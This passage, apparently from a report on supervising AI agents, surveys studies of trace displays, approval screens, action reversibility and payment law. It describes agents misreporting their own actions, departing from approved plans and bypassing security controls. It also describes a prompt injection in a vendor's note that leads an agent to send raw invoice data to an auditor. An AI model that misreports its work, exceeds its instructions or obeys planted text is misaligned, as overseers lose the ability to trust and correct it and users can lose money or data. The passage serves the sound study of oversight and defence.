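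The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed avoided such reading in several ways. Many treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, and accepted code because it passed its tests. They skimmed the agent's output and summaries for anything odd. When they didn't know a programming language or library well, some simply trusted the agent. These habits save time, but each relies on an assumption instead of observation. For instance, the plan shows what the agent did only if the agent followed it.

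A better display should help, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried several. In one study, 12 people judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct, using a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to screenshots, or a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They identified wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks, but the participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process without the details where the errors were.

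The researchers then built an interface around the checklist and tested it against the original trace, again with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy barely changed (0.18), and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). A modest gain in accuracy could easily go undetected in a study this small. But a display that makes people faster and more confident without improving their accuracy could lead the manager to approve a wrong payment sooner.

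A manager with ten minutes can therefore barely observe the trace of 300 calls. One reason to keep it is that an investigator with a week might find it very useful.

### A truthful summary with one e-mail missing

A short summary is quick to read, but it can leave out actions the manager needs to know about. The closing message "I paid 30 invoices and told the suppliers" could be true even if the agent had also sent a 31st e-mail promising one supplier faster payment in future. The manager would receive the same message whether or not the agent had sent that e-mail, so she couldn't tell which had happened, however carefully she read it.

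She needs information that differs between the two runs. If the harness added its own line, "31 e-mails sent", she would know to look for the extra one. The harness should do the counting, because an agent that left the e-mail out of its summary might also leave it out of its count.

Agents also report things that never happened. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used an AI model to identify 6,623 failures in delegated work described in them, which the researchers sorted into 23 types. In 10.3% of the failures, the agent had misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had reported updating 15 files but had left one unchanged. In a further 11.5%, the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved, so developers who treat the plan as a record of the work can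 be misled.

These percentages cover only failures that people noticed and chose to post about, so they don't measure how often agents fail. An omitted e-mail that nobody discovered, for example, would not be counted. The researchers therefore also asked 73 experienced users to rate failures described in short scenarios. Across the 23 types, the more serious a failure seemed, the harder people expected it to be to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). The types that were both serious and hard to notice included bypassing security controls, taking consequential steps without asking, and misreporting actions.

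Each type of failure had only 14 to 17 raters, and about half the ratings came from people who had not experienced the failure. Those who had experienced it rated it as easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible. That may be partly a selection effect, since users who never notice a failure don't know they have had it.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Sometimes the manager can see and understand every step and still miss what the steps do together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) gives an example close to the invoice run. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the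 auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and allowed the agent to send files, and the file's name looks harmless. The request breaks her rule only because of where the file's contents came from.

The researchers designed an approval screen around the consequence of an action. It has four elements:

1. The user's original restriction, word for word.
2. The exact action that will run, taken from the harness's records and not from the agent's description.
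3. One statement of what the action and the earlier steps will do together, such as that the attachment contains material built from raw invoice rows and will go to the auditor.
4. Links from that statement to the recorded events behind it.

The screen doesn't tell the user whether the action breaks her rule. She has to compare the statement with the restriction herself.

To produce the statement, the software tracks where each file came from. A new file inherits the history of everything the agent read to make it, even if little of that material ended up in it. The software is deliberately cautious and treats a file that might contain raw rows as one that does. If the record is incomplete, it reports the gap instead of treating the action as safe.

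The researchers tested the screen on 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four designs. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six legitimate and six that broke the user's restriction.

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
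| The arguments, the restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design. A single sentence may be too short to convey such a link.

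Even with the best screen in this study, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Real users would see mostly legitimate ones and would probably become less alert.

Hossain and colleagues also tested the tracking software without people. It flagged 107 of 120 scripted violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 legitimate actions. It caught 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of those steps. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested nine measures of single steps for detecting runs that had left their authorised task. The best scored about 73%, where guessing would score 50%.

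The software can also block actions by itself. When it did, runs with an unauthorised effect fell from 52 of 120 to 6 for one agent and from 58 of 120 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Both agents used small open models, and the software had a complete record of their actions. When part of the record was missing, it detected 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps.

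### The agent's own account

An agent's closing report is a poor substitute for observing its actions, since Smyth et al. and Yang et al. both found that agents often overstated what they had done. Many agents also write out their reasoning before each action. That reasoning could be more valuable than the report because it can show the manager what the agent is about to do while she can still stop it.

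Before studying human supervisors, Tang and colleagues ran six agents through the same 16 manipulative designs and read the agents' stated reasons. One agent, built on Claude 3.7, came to a pre-ticked box for sharing information and wrote that it didn't need to do anything because the box was already ticked. A supervisor who read that line could have unticked the box.

No agent mentioned the manipulation in its stated reasons in more than six of the 16 tasks, although all six agents avoided several of the manipulative designs. An agent built on GPT-4o avoided one emotionally worded offer and explained only that it was selecting the first item with a reasonable price. That explanation may well have been true, but a supervisor who took the agent's success as a sign that it recognised manipulation would have been wrong, and might have trusted it with a harder case. These models are now old,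 and newer ones may give more informative reasons.

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also saw gaps between what agents wrote and what they did. One estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, but sounded confident anyway. That figure is one person's impression, and it is hard to see how a user could measure it. Passi and Singh, who are more critical, consider an agent's narration of its actions a poor and possibly harmful substitute for reliable records, because it can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Their criticism applies most clearly to explanations written after the event, when the agent may be constructing a plausible story. In the study by Tang and colleagues, for example, Operator gave its reasons only when the researchers asked afterwards.

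None of these studies tested whether the written reasoning matched the process inside the model that produced the action, which is much harder to establish than whether a file exists or a payment went through. For now, the manager can treat written reasoning as a source of warnings. If the agent writes that it will use the new account number because the invoice is more recent, she has good grounds to stop it. But if it writes that it has checked the account, she still has to compare the number with the ledger. Mittal and colleagues recommend showing users evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or short replays, so they don't have to rely on the agent's report.

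### Too much to watch

There is good evidence that people overseeing agents already have more to read than they can manage. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, showing people the full log instead of the short description more than doubled their time per decision and raised their workload ratings from 27 to 44 on a standard scale. Eight of the 22 people who supervised Operator said they switched between its written plan and the live screen, and often missed actions while doing so. An obvious objection to showing people more, then, is that it will make their oversight worse.

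The second part doesn't follow. People in the approval experiment approved fewer unsafe actions when they got more information, despite the extra effort. But they made only 12 decisions each, in sessions of about 20 minutes. The invoice run contains 60 payments and letters. At 33 seconds each, the manager would spend 33 minutes approving them, and her attention would probably fade well before the end. She could review more information for each decision without losing focus only if she had fewer decisions to make.

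Passi and Singh propose that software should show people the few signs they need to recognise a failure while they can still act. They call this "actionable" transparency, as opposed to exhaustive transparency. Their example comes from Ryo, the lead researcher in the fly laboratory. One task required an agent to work out when each of a fly's legs was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly moves them alternately, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, he can see at a glance that the analysis has already gone wrong.

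The manager's equivalent might be an alert whenever the account number on an invoice differs from the one in the ledger. She could then examine that one payment instead of the whole trace.

Such signs reveal only the failures that somebody expected. Ryo also described an error that occurred when the agent moved data from one programming language to another. One language counts from zero and the other from one, so every label shifted by a single video frame, but the plot still looked right. The account alert would also miss a promise of faster payment. The manager therefore needs access to the complete record behind a short display, to look further when something seems odd.

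Somebody also has to know which signs matter. This is why Passi and Singh treat observation as only one of four conditions for effective oversight:

- **Knowledge:** the user understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** she can see and interpret its actions, intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its output.
- **Control:** she can direct and limit it, for example by restricting its tools or requiring confirmation.
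- **Intervention:** she can step in promptly to pause, redirect or roll back its work.

Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. Ryo could recognise a bad plot because he knew how flies walk, and Yue could see her e-mails disappearing but had no working control from her phone. Passi and Singh found that builders of the products they observed concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, and neglected knowledge and observation. They suggest this is because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. This is a judgement from fieldwork, not a count of products, but it fits the approval experiment, where people who saw only a conventional prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

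## What it means for an action to be reversible

The manager can still correct a mistake she notices too late to stop, as long as the action is reversible. An action is reversible to the extent that someone can restore the state that existed before it, which depends on who has to restore it, how much time they have and what it costs.

### The planning definition

The simplest exact definition comes from automated planning, a field of AI in which software searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. A state is the set of facts true at one moment, and each action adds some facts and removes others. An action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the state before it.

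Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, make this precise. Let a[s] be the state that results from taking action a in state s, and let S be the set of states under consideration. Then a is uniformly reversible over S if there is one sequence of actions π such that

π[a[s]] = s for every state s in S in which a is possible.

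Whether an action is reversible can depend on S, the set of possible starting states. Suppose each supplier in the ledger has a box marked "approved". If the agent clears a ticked box, anyone can reverse that by ticking it again. But if the agent's action is "make sure the box is ticked", the box may have been ticked or empty beforehand, and no single sequence of actions restores both states. The action is reversible if S includes only states in which the box was empty. A looser definition allows a different sequence for each starting state, but then whoever reverses the action has to know which state it was.

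A planning program can use this definition to avoid dead ends. The manager also needs to know who can perform the sequence, how long it will remain possible, how much time and money it would take, and who has already seen or acted on the change. A refund would restore the firm's bank balance, but only the supplier can send it. A mail service may keep trashed messages for a month and then erase them. The manager could rebuild a deleted ledger from the original invoices, but it might take a week. Whether she can reverse an e-mail depends on what the state includes. Deleting every copy of the message restores the contents of the mailboxes, but no action can restore a state that also includes what the supplier knows.

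In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) assign each action a cost and ask whether it can be reversed within a budget. In their example of a shopping agent, every action costs 1 except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart is reversible at a cost of 1, because the agent can remove the item if it was added, or search for another if it sold out first.

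Reversing an order takes more effort, because the agent has to get back to a cart with a suitable item in it. Before the order ships, the agent can cancel, search and add an item again, for a total effort of 3. Afterwards it has to return the item first, which raises the total to at least 12. There is no upper limit, because an item can sell out each time the agent tries to add it.

Canonaco and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak budget, which covers the cheapest reversal that might work, from a strong budget, which covers the worst-case cost of a reversal that is sure to work. They suggest that an agent may need human approval for any action without an acceptable strong budget. Part of the cost comes from requiring a return to the exact earlier state. A customer who only wants to get rid of the purchase would pay 1 to cancel it or 10 to return it, and wouldn't need the cart restored.

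### Three requirements and five classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, developed a classification for the tools that agents use in practice. They set three requirements for exact restoration:

1. Somebody recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. Whoever is to undo the action can already write that state back, without another person's help.
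3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

These conditions can fail separately. The manager might see in a log which account number the agent overwrote but not have permission to change it back. Conditions that hold at first can also fail later, because the software may delete old versions, an administrator may withdraw her access, or more people may see the change.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from R0 to R4. The steps of the invoice run fit into them as follows:

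| Class | What recovery takes | Steps in the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Find the e-mail, read the invoice, match it to an order |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Enter the invoice in the ledger |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent, at a limited and known cost | None |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Pay the supplier |
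| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Write to the supplier |

Of the 180 calls, 90 are therefore in R0 and 30 each in R1, R3 and R4. The ledger entry belongs in R1 only if the ledger keeps its earlier versions and no outsider relies on it yet. The payment is in R3 because the manager can't get the money back without somebody else's help, though the payment system's rules could make this easier or harder. If a supplier had agreed in advance to refund mistakes for a fixed fee, the payment would be in R2. The letter is in R4 because Waghmare and Sufi count any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message later.

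When a call has several effects, the least recoverable one determines its class. A tool that the classifier doesn't recognise goes into R4. The classes don't cover malfunctions, where a call doesn't do what the agent requested.

If an action changes a record and also happens to notify somebody, Waghmare and Sufi classify it by the record alone, a convention that is harder to defend. If the ledger automatically e-mailed the firm's outside accountant about every new entry, the entry would stay in R1 although an outsider had seen it, which seems to conflict with the requirement that nobody has. They acknowledge that the boundary between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

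### When restoring the earlier state does damage

Suppose the agent edits a shared file, a colleague then edits another paragraph, and the manager later notices that the agent's edit was wrong. Restoring the copy from before the agent's edit returns the file to exactly its earlier state, as the planning definition requires, but it also deletes the colleague's work.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an edit on four small text files, with the same results for each file:

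| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to decide | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to decide | Leaves the file for a person to decide |

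The same thing happened with a database. An agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and the researchers undid the agent's action by deleting the table. The database matched its original state, but the new row was gone. A check for later changes would have stopped the deletion and kept the row, but it would also have left the agent's table in place.

In a version-control system, the usual command for undoing the latest commit (a saved set of changes) went wrong in another way. A colleague had made a commit after the agent's, so the command removed the colleague's commit from the current history and left the agent's in place.

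The state that would exist now if the agent had never acted is a better target for an undo than the earlier state. The merged file reached that target when the agent's and the colleague's edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, no mechanical rule could determine what the colleague would have written without the agent's edit, so a person had to decide. The researchers chose these small tests on a few artificial files and databases to probe particular claims about recovery, so the results show how an undo can go wrong but not how often it does.

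Neither target can be met once people have read a public post. Deleting the post restores the website, but the readers still know what it said, and some may have copied it or acted on it. Waghmare and Sufi give this example but did not test it. If nobody had read the post, deleting it would be a complete reversal. But the post's author can rarely be sure of that, so it makes sense to treat publication as irreversible from the start.

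Reversibility can also depend on details that a user is unlikely to check. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab with an unsaved draft in a plain text box, the draft came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. In a rich-text editor, the draft was lost in all three. Closing a tab therefore doesn't belong to a single reversibility class. If the manager's agent closes a tab with a half-written letter in it, she could lose the letter or get it back in a second, depending on the browser and the website.

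### Severity, permission and compensation

An action can be hard to reverse and still do little harm. A $5 payment to the wrong supplier might be impossible to recover, but hardly anyone would care. An agent that deletes a hospital's patient records could do serious harm in one afternoon, even if technicians restore every record by the evening. Severity is how much harm an action does, including any harm done before someone reverses it. The person overseeing the agent needs to consider both severity and reversibility, since she should worry most about actions that are severe and hard to reverse.

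Whether an action is permitted is also separate from whether it is reversible. The manager asked the agent to write to the suppliers, so it may send those letters even though nobody can take them back. Reading the payroll folder without authority changes nothing, so it falls in R0, but it is still overreach. A safeguard that checked only reversibility would allow it.

Compensation, which is easy to mistake for reversal, makes up for an action without restoring the earlier state. A refund, for example, may return a firm's balance to what it was, but the bank statement has two extra entries, and the firm went without the money for a while. The lasting difference can be trivial. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, creating and then dropping a table with automatic row numbers left behind an empty internal table. They count this as compensation because the database is not exactly as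 it was, though most users would never notice.

Researchers differ on how much of an action's effect may acceptably remain after an attempt to undo it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar scheme with four classes: actions that change nothing, reversible ones, compensable ones and irreversible ones. It classes a sent e-mail as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction, and a settled financial transaction as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi would put the e-mail in their irreversible class, and their criteria would put a payment in R3 if a bank or the recipient might return it.

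Both views of the e-mail can be right, depending on what it says. A correction is probably enough if the agent gave a supplier the wrong delivery date, but not if it disclosed what everyone at the firm earns. The same tool sends both messages, so a label on the tool can't distinguish between them. Waghmare and Sufi's choice is the safer default, but it treats many harmless e-mails as irreversible.

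### How well the classes hold up

Many agents use outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, the programs that offer the tools. They put 333 (62.1%) in R0, the class for tools that change nothing. Of the other 203, they put 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, the irreversible class. R4 therefore holds 21.5% of all the tools and more than half of those that change anything.

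That share is high partly because each tool is classed by its broadest effect. A tool that can run any command that changes a database is in R4, even if an agent mostly uses it to update single rows, which anyone who saved the old values could restore. The classifier has rules that lower the class for some narrow uses, but the count of 115 doesn't include those adjustments. It also counts tools, so it doesn't show how often agents do something irreversible.

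The classes are draft judgements, which the researchers made with the help of AI. To check them, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and reached a rating for 148. Only 75 of those ratings (50.7%) matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The agreement varied greatly between classes:

| Class in the registry | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 28 of 34 |
| R1, restorable | 1 of 31 |
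| R2, compensable | 5 of 16 |
| R3, hard to recover | 11 of 33 |
| R4, irreversible | 30 of 34 |

The sample included every tool in R1 and R2, where agreement was poor, so 50.7% understates agreement across the whole registry. Weighting each class by its real size gives about 74%. But Sufi moved 30 of the 31 tools in R1 to a higher class, which matters because R1 is where an agent might be allowed to act without asking. Many of the disagreements in the review came from different assumptions about whether outsiders could see a change and who could perform the recovery. Somebody who knows only what a tool does can't answer either question, since both depend on where and how a firm uses it.

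The review was not independent. Sufi is a co-author and, for 139 of the tools, approved, in batches, ratings that an AI model had proposed. Some of the proposed ratings were wrong. The review shows that the classes are hard to apply, but not which of the two ratings is correct.

Model Context Protocol (2026) also describes four yes-or-no hints that a server can attach to each tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world. None of them covers whether anyone can undo the action. "Destructive" here means the opposite of "additive", so a public post isn't destructive even though its author can't take it back. Deleting a file is destructive but often easy to reverse. It may also be safe to repeat, since the file is already gone.

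Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes for the 481 tools whose labels they could verify. The resulting class differed from the registry's for 118 tools (24.5%), and was higher for 85 and lower for 33. Some mismatch was unavoidable, because no combination of hints corresponds to R2. More worryingly, ten tools in the registry's irreversible class had hints that described them as read-only. Either the hints or the registry must be wrong about those tools, and the comparison can't show which. A dishonest server could also mislabel its tools, so under the MCP specification, client software should not trust hints from untrusted servers.

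Waghmare and Sufi also applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. The agents had worked on simulated tasks such as banking, travel and customer service. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent read. The researchers compared two gates, meaning software that pauses an agent to get a person's approval, by counting the calls at which each would have paused the agent. Their own gate pauses the agent at any call in R2 or above, while a simpler one pauses it before every call that writes data.

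The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of those to a particular action. Their gate would have paused before that action in all 29 runs, and the simpler gate in 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the two gates would have paused almost equally often, 1,904 and 1,895 times, respectively.

The better result, however, comes from an extra rule for agents that have already read some data, not from the reversibility classes. The rule moves any tool that could send data out into R4 unless the destination is on an approved list, and the researchers counted fetching a web page as one of these tools. When they treated it as ordinary reading instead, their gate caught 18 of 29 attacks, the same number as the simpler gate, and asked 1,891 times. In these runs, the classes did no better than a distinction between reading and writing.

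None of these results measures how much harm the classes would prevent. The replay counts pauses at which nobody approved or refused anything, and each record continues unchanged, although a real refusal would have changed what the agent did next. A real user might have approved the attack, as people did with almost a quarter of the unsafe requests on the best screen that Hossain and colleagues tested. The review and the comparison of labels measure only whether two judgements agree, and both judgements could be wrong. To measure harm, researchers would have to run agents with and without the gate, let people make the decisions, and compare the damage.

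### Scores for reversibility

Classes don't show how reversible a whole task is. For that, Zhai and colleagues propose a ratio, the share of a task's tools whose actions change nothing or are exactly reversible. For the invoice run it is 4 out of 6, or 0.67. They conclude that at least a third of the actions in such a run will have effects that nobody can exactly reverse. This is right for the invoices because the agent uses each tool equally often, but it doesn't hold in general because the ratio counts tools, not actions. For example, an agent with access to an e-mail tool might read a hundred files and send one message.

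*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each action's reversibility from 0 to 1, using a hand-written list of which tools can undo which others. An action with an exact inverse gets a score equal to the list-writer's confidence in that inverse, usually close to 1. If the action can only be compensated, the system multiplies the confidence by the share of value that the compensation preserves. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 10%, the score would be 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Actions that have outside effects or permanently use something up score 0.

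A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step brings the whole sequence to 0. If the score were an average, an agent could hide an unrecoverable payment among a hundred harmless searches. The system blocks any data change that scores below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Task performance improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger models lost points. Five of the six models did worse on the shop tasks, by as much as 0.24 points. The system often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may reasonably request.

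Even the gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with one model on the airline tasks, the researchers let the system approve only actions with an exact inverse. Their list of such actions included none for the airline, so the system blocked almost every change. The agent's score rose by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent may benefit just from making fewer changes. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, task scores don't measure prevented harm, and nobody checked whether the blocked actions would have been harmful.

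Scoring by the weakest step also ignores the amount of damage, since one irreversible step and a hundred both give 0. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by collecting rewards. A penalty for making the earlier state unreachable is the same for breaking one vase or a hundred, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest. They proposed penalising the agent for the options it destroys instead.

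Let R(x; s) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, from 0 (impossible) to 1. The penalty compares the current state x with a baseline state b, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. With N possible states, it is

d(x; b) = (1/N) × Σₛ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0).

The sum runs over all N states, and each one counts only if it has become harder to reach. Suppose a folder contains three files, and the agent can delete any of them but can't restore them. There are eight possible states, one for each combination of surviving files, and all eight are reachable while the folder is full. After the agent deletes one file, four states are unreachable, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. After it deletes all three, every state except the empty folder is unreachable, so the penalty is 7/8 = 0.875. If the agent could restore the files from a backup, every state would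 still be reachable and the penalty would be 0.

The designer multiplies the penalty by a chosen factor and subtracts it from the reward for the task. This allows an irreversible action when the reward outweighs the penalty. In Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an agent should walk around a vase, because the detour takes little effort, but it has to break eggs to make an omelette.

The choice of baseline raises the same problem as the colleague's edit. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent also has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In one simulation, an agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted removes that incentive but can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. An agent that had earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt put the vase back on the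 belt, because it would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, and this baseline avoided both faults in their tests.

They ran their simulations on small grids, where a program can compute which states are reachable from which. They say the exact calculation is not feasible for anything much more complex and suggest using a sample of representative states. The formula measures what the agent can still reach, but the manager needs to know what she can restore herself. It also gives every state the same weight, although she cares far more about keeping the firm solvent than about the order of its folders.

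### From single calls to whole chains

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. By a rough calculation that assumes each call carries this risk independently, a chain of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one irreversible call (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). For a chain of 180 calls, the chance would be about 76%.

But the calls in a chain are not independent, and the share of chains with an irreversible call depends heavily on how those calls are distributed. At 0.8%, a chain of 100 calls contains 0.8 irreversible calls on average. If no chain had more than one, 80% of chains would have one. If all the irreversible calls came from chains that contained nothing else, only 0.8% of chains would have any. If they all came from chains like the invoice run, in which a third of the calls pay or write to somebody, the share would be 2.4%.

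In real use, irreversible calls probably cluster, because an agent's task largely determines which tools it uses. An agent that fixes a program may edit and test files for hours without any external effect, while one that sends reminders repeats the same irreversible step for every recipient. Tasks differed widely in the runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed. In the runs without attacks, their gate would have required confirmation for 6 of 127 calls in the travel tasks and 47 of 116 in those that used the workplace messaging service Slack. These counts include all calls in R2 or above, not just irreversible ones, and the tasks were artificial.

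If irreversible calls cluster, the share of chains containing one would fall below 55%, and some users would face many such calls. But many tasks consist of a long search followed by one commitment, such as booking a flight. That pattern spreads irreversible calls over many chains and pushes the share up towards 80%. Anthropic's sample of single calls can't show which effect is stronger.

The 0.8% may also be out of date. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied 177,436 publicly available MCP tools and found that software development accounted for 67% of them and 90% of server downloads. Over the 16 months to February 2026, tools that change something, rather than read or analyse data, grew from 27% to 65% of use. Most of these tools do things like edit files, which people can often reverse, but some make financial transactions. As agents take on more work outside programming,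 the share of irreversible calls could rise.

The figure also depends on the definition of "irreversible". Sufi's review shows how far two ratings of the same tool can differ. If the definition included payments that a bank might recover with some effort, the figure would be higher. The manager doesn't need an average to assess her own risk, though, because she can see from the task that every invoice run will include payments and letters.

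## Payments and messages

A bank could reverse a payment in a second by changing its records, but the payment system's rules determine whether it may. The manager's chance of recovering a mistaken payment therefore depends heavily on how the agent paid. Waghmare and Sufi class such payments as hard to recover because she needs somebody else's help. Only some payment methods oblige anyone to help her.

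### Four ways to pay the wrong account

The table shows the position in the United States.

| Payment | Who can reverse it | On what grounds | Within what time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit card | The card issuer | The charge was unauthorised or wrong, or the goods never came | The customer must write within 60 days of the statement |
| Bank wire | The sender at first, then only the banks | At first none needed; once the recipient's bank accepts the payment, fraud or certain mistakes | The sender's own right ends when her bank carries out the order, often within minutes |
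| Instant transfer | The recipient, or the recipient's bank if it agrees | No general right to a reversal | The payment is final within seconds |
| Bitcoin transfer | Whoever controls the receiving address | None that anyone can enforce through the network | The transfer is practically final after a few confirmations, often within an hour |

Cards offer the most protection because the issuer can reclaim the money from the merchant's bank (a chargeback). The 60-day limit for disputing a charge comes from Regulation Z, which covers consumer credit. A firm that pays by card relies mainly on the card networks' rules, which often allow about 120 days. Neither set of rules is meant for cases where the charge is correct but the agent shouldn't have made the purchase. In those cases, the customer usually needs the merchant to accept a return.

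Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the US states have adopted, governs bank wires. Once the recipient's bank has accepted a wire, the bank can agree to cancel it only if the order was unauthorised or the sender mistakenly paid twice, paid the wrong recipient or paid too much. Even then, somebody has to get the money back from the recipient, who may have spent it.

Article 4A also lets the recipient's bank rely on the account number alone when the name and number on a wire belong to different people, as long as the bank doesn't know about the mismatch. When paying the invoice with the changed account number, the agent could therefore enter the supplier's name correctly and still pay a stranger.

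Instant transfers are harder to recover because they leave no time to cancel. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient's bank doesn't have to return it. The UK has partly addressed this by normally requiring banks to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and small charities whom a fraudster has tricked into making a bank transfer, even if the money is never recovered. Victims must claim within 13 months. The sending and receiving firms each pay half of the reimbursement, which is capped at £85,000 (Freshfields, 2026).

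The scheme doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as paying the wrong supplier. It is also unclear how it would apply if the fraudster deceived the agent and never contacted its user. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, asks who should bear the loss in that case and argues that regulation has not caught up. Freshfields warns that payment firms could face large losses if a similar scheme covered agents, because an agent can authorise many payments in a short time.

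Bitcoin has no institution that can reverse a payment. A court can order a known recipient to return the coins, but it can't make the network return them. Some other tokens have an issuer that can freeze them, which stops the recipient from moving the money but doesn't by itself return it.

Before the run starts, the manager can use these differences to decide how the agent can pay. An agent that can pay only by card exposes the firm to less risk of permanent loss than one that can make instant transfers. However, many suppliers don't accept cards.

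### Payments beyond the user's instructions

Much of the legal protection for payments depends on whether the customer authorised them. This is harder to decide when an agent oversteps its instructions, because the user did authorise it to make some kind of payment.

In the US, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers. *Regulation and Compliance*, an online guide to the rules on agent payments, quotes the official interpretation, which says that a transfer still counts as authorised if a consumer gives another person the means to make transfers and that person "exceeds the authority given". On this reading, a consumer who gives an agent her bank login and a budget of $100 bears the loss if it spends $1,000. She can protect herself from further losses by telling the bank that the agent no longer has her permission.

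The interpretation arguably doesn't apply to software, because it was written for people and the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. Even so, if the agent is only a tool, the consumer arguably made the transfer herself and would still bear the loss.

Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts. Under Article 4A, a firm is generally responsible for a wire if its bank verified the order using a reasonable security procedure they had both agreed on. An agent using the firm's credentials would pass that check, so the manager's firm would usually bear the loss too.

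UK law is less clear. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 generally require a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, provided the customer reports it without undue delay and within 13 months. A payment is authorised if the customer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The manager's instruction to "settle this month's supplier invoices" looks like consent to a series, but that consent may not cover a payment to an account that doesn't belong to the supplier. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, says the core issue is deciding when an agent's payment exceeds the payer's authority. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* gives a very similar example, in which an agent is told to pay every invoice that matches an approved order. Nobody confirms the individual payments, which result from the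 software's interpretation of a standing instruction.

A bank would struggle to apply either country's test, because it may be able to see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that this problem came up at a banking conference in November.

### The error rule for electronic agents

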